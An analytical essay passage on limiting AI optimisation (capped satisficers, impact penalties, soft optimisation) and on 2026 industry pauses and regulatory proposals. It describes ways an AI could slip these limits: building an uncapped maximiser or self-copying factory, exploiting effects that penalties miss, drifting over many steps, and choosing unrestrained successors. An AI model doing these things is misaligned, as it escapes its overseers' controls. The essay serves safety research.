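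A designer can also put the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong's original satisficer would accept a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The capped agent would much rather have nine for certain, so it has a good reason not to hand control to an uncapped maximiser. But Armstrong points out that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser. It may obsessively recount its nine paperclips, because each count makes it slightly more certain that they are there.

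### Building a maximiser instead

An agent that is forbidden to rewrite itself could still build another machine. One of Armstrong's readers thought this was the real danger, because a simple way to meet a target is often to build a machine that gathers resources, and that machine may carry on after the target is met. Another pointed out that the machine need not be a maximiser to be dangerous, since a paperclip factory that copies itself would be dangerous enough.

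Weak search offers little protection here. A satisficer takes the first adequate plan it finds, which may be the self-copying factory, and it would not keep searching for a less drastic one.

A penalty on large effects addresses this more directly. The designer measures how much the agent changes the world compared with doing nothing, and subtracts that from the agent's score. Such a penalty would discourage the factory, provided that it counts what the factory does after the agent has finished. Gillen considers these penalties useful but secondary, because they deal with one particularly bad symptom of a flawed target, while soft optimisation limits the search for its flaws in general. That seems right for flaws that only a hard search would find, but the penalty helps more than soft optimisation when a destructive plan is easy to find. The penalty is still a proxy, though, and an agent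 could exploit any large effects that the penalty fails to measure.

### Many mild steps

An agent that never rewrites itself or builds anything can still end up far from its base distribution, because the pressure from separate choices adds up. Even if it only picks at random from the better half of what people would do in each situation, 20 choices can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Gillen accepts that soft optimisation may "drift off the rails" in this way, and considers this the main criticism of impact penalties that also applies to his own proposal.

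How much this matters depends on whether the choices are connected. If the agent answers 1,000 unrelated letters, choosing each reply from the better half can at most double that letter's expected harm, so the total at most doubles. There is no such guarantee if the harm requires a sequence of steps. A commenter on Gillen's essay noted that limiting each choice separately works when a plan divides into independent parts, but suspected that few plans do.

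The alternative is to limit the whole course of action. Suppose a developer wants no sequence of 1,000 steps to become more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the agent simply imitated people. If the agent divides this allowance equally, it can discard only about the worst 0.5% of its options at each step, which is hardly different from imitation. It would probably do better to choose from the top tenth of its options at two important steps and imitate people at the other 998. But imitation becomes less trustworthy if those two steps lead somewhere unfamiliar, because the demonstrations may contain little about what people would do there.

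A limit based on uncertainty can also loosen as the agent learns. Gillen's agent holds back because its learned values may be wrong. A commenter worried that such an agent would treat human values as a fact to discover, become completely certain that it had found them, and then optimise without restraint. Gillen replied that his agent keeps the same distribution over possible values throughout deployment. This prevents the agent from becoming certain in that way, but it also means the agent can't correct its values from experience.

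### Errors that pass to successors

An agent that keeps to its own limit on optimisation may still help design systems that have none. John Wentworth hoped that networks would learn a basically correct concept of human values, but he warned that small alignment errors may grow when AI systems design their successors.

Whether the errors grow depends on how each generation handles the ones it inherits. Suppose the first system disagrees with people about 0.1% of important decisions, and each generation introduces another 0.1% when it trains the next.

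| What happens to inherited error | Disagreement in the tenth successor |
| --- | --- |
| Each generation halves it | 0.2% |
| It passes on unchanged | 1.1% |
| It grows by half each time | 17% |

A system left to itself has some reason to pass its values on unchanged, mistakes included, because a successor that shares them will do more to further them. Halving the error requires new information about what people want, so people must still be able to check the work. Even the middle row may understate the harm, because the same rate of disagreement can do more damage if each successor also searches harder than the last.

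A system that optimises only weakly may also fail to pass that limit on to a successor. Searching weakly for a good successor gives it no particular reason to choose one that is itself limited. If it ranks designs by performance, those without a limit will tend to rank highest, so choosing at random from the top few will usually produce a successor without one.

Gillen plans to rely on soft optimisation only until an early system has helped to find a more permanent solution to alignment. This is much easier than restraining systems permanently, but its success depends heavily on how long that solution takes to find. If the limit has a 10% chance of failing each year, it has an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 35% chance of lasting ten.

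Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even if AI speeds up the research. Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement, a plan that depends on temporary restraint needs some reason to expect faster progress on alignment.

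### The pressure to relax the limit

A developer who restrains a system for years has to compete with others who may not restrain theirs. Suppose two developers each earn 10 while both restrain their systems. If one relaxes its limit, it wins customers from the other, and their incomes become 15 and 4. The added risk costs each of them 3, leaving the first with 12 and the second with 1. If both relax, they split the market again but bear twice the added risk, leaving each with 4. Each developer does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer 10 to 4. A fine of more than 3 for relaxing would make restraint the better choice, but if inspectors caught only half the cases, the fine would have to exceed 6.

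Both kinds of behaviour occurred in 2026. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, which is almost exactly the reasoning in the example.

By late summer, however, several companies were moving toward slower development. In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Within hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed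 on 1 October after strengthening its security (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, that smaller-scale research continued, and that the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

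These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes pause despite competition. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining starts. It also quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

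In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei therefore asked for legislation. His proposals include independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that in the eleven weeks since his first essay there had been a voluntary accord but no new laws or real enforcement. It also quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, who called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that developers of small custom models can't.

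Exempting small developers would leave a gap that matters especially for weak optimisation, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further against their own scorer, with no limit on how far it moves from its base.

### Limits on capability and limits on optimisation

Most of these measures limit how capable AI systems become, or how soon. They do not directly limit how hard a given system optimises its target. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, the company thinks the most promising basis for such limits is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

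perplexity = e^(average of −log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction.

Perplexity is a poor guide to optimisation pressure. A pretrained network can predict text extremely well before anyone trains it to raise a score, and reinforcement learning can then make it far more likely to exploit a scorer without improving its predictions. A developer could also run a very capable model as a quantilizer with q = 10%, which would limit the pressure from that selection to at most 2.3 nats.

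A cap on capability and a limit on optimisation each cover cases that the other misses. OpenAI argues for a cap on capability on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Weak optimisation does not address that problem, because it guards against errors in the target. Under a cap on capability, however, a developer could still train a permitted model as hard as they like against a flawed scorer. The cap might also slow progress on fidelity, if better prediction brings a network's concepts closer to human ones.

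Slower progress would still give Gillen's plan more time. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. A new model can therefore start at once on alignment research, which Gillen wants done first. But the wait does not limit how hard the model optimises during that research, and a persuasive mistake there may be much harder to spot than one in a summary of a Reddit post.
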